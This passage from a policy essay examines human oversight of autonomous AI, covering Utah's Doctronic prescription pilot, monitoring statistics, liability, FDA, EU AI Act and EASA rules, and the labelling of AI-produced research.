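Both sides in Utah accept that the system needs operating limits, but they disagree about how tight the limits should be. Tighter limits exclude people who might benefit, and they require some way to detect when a patient falls outside them. In May the Office proposed that Doctronic ask patients renewing a blood thinner about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and recent or planned surgery, and send them to a doctor if they answer yes to any of these. The questions take a few minutes, but they work only if patients have noticed the problem and report it.

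Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before Doctronic's system went into use. The pilot now provides such data, but agreement with doctors is a limited measure, because a doctor and the machine can both approve a renewal that harms the patient. It would be better to assign patients at random to Doctronic or to ordinary renewal and compare their missed doses and hospital admissions. Serious harm from a renewal is rare, so the trial would need many patients and take time, while others waited for a service that may help them.

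Utah removes review in stages. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla, the acne pilot, can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops" (patients who must not have the drug). Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of the 95% threshold, but its contract with Utah lists that rate as a benchmark without setting a pass mark.

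A rule of no missed hard stops is a strict test only if the trial includes enough patients who have one. The first stage covers 100 patients. If ten of them should not have the drug and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

The main drawback of reviewing every case is the time it takes doctors. If checking a recommended renewal took three minutes, doctors would spend 36 hours on the 720 recommendations in the table and find 65 that needed more information, or one for every 33 minutes of work. That seems worthwhile for blood thinners, but less so for hay fever tablets.

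After full review ends, the state depends on monitoring. Doctronic must send monthly reports and pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. However, a patient who has a stroke may never tell the company that renewed her prescription. Checking a small sample of renewals can also miss rare errors. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would include at least one dangerous renewal only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a 10% sample about 65% of the time. Reviewers would do better to check more of the renewals for high-risk drugs and fewer of the others.

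Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned in a commentary that companies may substantially change a system after a customer has accepted it, without the scrutiny it first received. Monitoring would therefore have to cover each new version. Utah's AI office is considering outside auditors, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). The auditors would need funding and access to private medical records.

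Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. This power is useful only if patients have another way to renew their prescriptions. If the pilot stopped tomorrow, pharmacists could provide some emergency refills while patients found a doctor. Stopping would be much harder if the service had millions of users and clinics had cut the staff who used to handle renewals. Keeping a working fallback therefore means continuing to pay for people and skills that may seem unnecessary. A fallback in surgery costs even more, because a surgeon has to be in the room and able to finish the operation.

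Smith and Mello both ask who is responsible if a renewal injures someone. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

Putting a doctor's name on the prescription is not enough. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. A doctor named on thousands of renewals she never saw would not meet Heidari and Mohseni's standard for a named person in research, because she could neither give reasons for the renewals nor reject them. She could more reasonably answer for the system's rules, such as which drugs are on the list and which answers send a patient to a doctor. Making someone answerable will lead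 doctors and insurers to charge for the risk or insist on more review.

Overseers need to know both the field and the machine. Questioning flecainide took medical knowledge. Doctronic's pilot also had an outside red-team test, in which specialists deliberately attacked the system and found potential weaknesses that few doctors would think to look for. One person rarely has both kinds of knowledge, so an oversight board needs members with each. Such people are scarce, and doctors also have an interest in the outcome. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told the Associated Press that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. If he is right, that is a reason not to let doctors decide alone, but a poor reason to leave them off the board.

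### Current rules for medical devices, robots and aircraft

In the United States, states license people to practise medicine, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, but some experts think it is a device that needs the FDA's approval. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach.

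In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, specialised software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90% of the others. The trial was convincing because the software answers one question about one kind of image, and specialists could establish the right answer for each patient. Manufacturers of AI devices that will change over time can ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists the intended changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. This would address much of Mello's concern about systems that change after approval, but only for products that go through the FDA.

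The FDA has no dedicated guidance yet for autonomous surgical robots. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* describes draft guidance from September 2026 on how manufacturers should test robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. The draft does not cover autonomous robots, although the agency thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. The FDA scheduled a workshop for December 2 and 3, 2026, to discuss the benefits, risks and terminology of autonomous and remotely operated robots.

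The European Union has a general rule on human oversight in Article 14 of its AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
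- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it may allow something like Utah's later phases. Its requirement for awareness of automation bias is reasonable but may achieve little, since even doctors who had taken a course on AI reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained errors.

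These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Act leaves most of the detail on aircraft to aviation law. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and set general standards for reliability, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026, but Ryan reported that EASA still had not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

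In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper on AI to Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person responsible may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". The paper prepares for future rules but does not permit airlines to fly without pilots. Article 14's stop button is of little use on an aircraft with nobody at the controls, because the aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. It needs something like Autoland as its safe state.

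### Research that nobody can explain yet

A regulator can at least observe what happens to patients and aircraft. When AI produces research that nobody can explain, other scientists may build on it without realising that no one understands it. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules to prevent this:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why the result holds.
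- An argument that depends on an unexplained result says so.
- Funders pay people to turn verified findings into understood ones, and universities give them credit for it.
- This work begins with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect which questions people pursue or what the answers mean for them.

A paper that used the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis to guarantee a fast test for prime numbers would state that the guarantee rests on a verified proof that no one had fully explained. Explaining the proof would also become a high priority if many other results came to depend on it. In mathematics, software could set this priority automatically, because Lean can trace which theorems a formal proof uses. A biologist would have to trace the dependence by reading.

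Reviewers can enforce the labels by asking authors who claim to understand a result to explain it. But understanding is a matter of degree, and authors will be tempted to claim it once they can explain a result roughly. It would help if the label reported each of Heidari and Mohseni's three dimensions of understanding separately.

Heidari and Mohseni's urgent-need exception applies to research itself, not to the use of treatments that have already worked in trials. When a faster result could save many lives, scientists could skip the work of understanding and let AI carry out the investigation and interpret the findings, though people would still decide what the research is for. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to make the exception, scientists must disclose it, and the results must get priority for later explanation.

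A democratic decision is the hardest requirement to meet, because an emergency may not leave time for one. In a fast-moving epidemic, a few weeks of deliberation could lead to more deaths than the exception would prevent. A legislature could avoid much of this delay by deciding in advance which emergencies qualify and who may declare one, as many countries do for other emergency powers. It could also set an expiry date for the exception, so that scientists do not keep working under it after the emergency ends.

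Overseers also need help keeping up with the volume of machine research, which labels do not provide. FARS, an automated research system, produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a tool that helps people decide which of these papers to examine. The tool maps the papers by subject similarity, colours them by an automated reviewer's score, and enlarges those that differ most from the rest. A language model also extracts each paper's faults from the written reviews, and people check and standardise the fault categories.

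Pal and Mueller tried the tool on the first 103 papers. About three-quarters scored between 5 and 6, within the range they call acceptable, so the scores alone were of little use for deciding which papers deserved attention. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related work or lacked adequate statistical tests. A supervisor who knows this could look for the same faults in other papers or ask the developers to fix the system that keeps making them.

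The tool does not check whether a paper's claims are true. It also inherits the automated reviewer's mistakes, so a paper with a subtle error and a high score would look safe on the map. A laboratory using such a tool should therefore have experts read a random sample of high-scoring papers to estimate how often the automated reviewer misses serious errors.

### Matching oversight to the task

How much oversight a task needs depends largely on how well people can check the result before relying on it and whether they can undo the harm from a wrong result. The table compares four tasks on both points.

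| Task | How well people can check it first | Whether they can undo the harm | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Very well, if they read the statement and definitions | Usually, by withdrawing the result | Let the machine work alone, run independent proof checkers, and label a proof that nobody can explain |
| Renewal of a low-risk drug | Fairly well, if a doctor has the patient's records | Usually, by stopping the drug | Remove review in stages, keep checking samples, and send doubtful cases to a doctor |
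| New drug | Well but slowly, through trials | Often not, for a patient it injures | Let the machine propose candidates, test them in stages on small groups first, and watch for late effects |
| Operation | Poorly, beyond obvious mistakes in the plan | Often not | Keep a surgeon present who can take over, and require the robot to stop when it reaches its limits |

A drug designed by AI and an operation performed by a surgical robot can do equally permanent harm, but they need different oversight. Researchers can test the drug on many people before doctors prescribe it widely, so it matters little whether a person could have designed it. Each operation is partly new because each patient's anatomy differs. Trials can show how often the robot succeeds, but a person or a machine still has to detect when a patient is unlike those in the trials.

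The same kind of task can belong in different rows depending on its use. If an engineer relies on a proof that a flight controller is stable, a wrong assumption can kill people, so she needs flight tests as well as a proof checker. Renewing a prescription for a blood thinner is closer to an operation than to renewing one for hay fever tablets, because a blood thinner can cause a brain haemorrhage, which stopping the drug cannot undo. Doctors should therefore keep reviewing these renewals for longer, perhaps permanently.

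One mistaken renewal may be easy to reverse, but a faulty update could repeat the same mistake for thousands of patients in a day. Regulators could reduce this danger by capping a new version's daily renewals until doctors have checked its first results.
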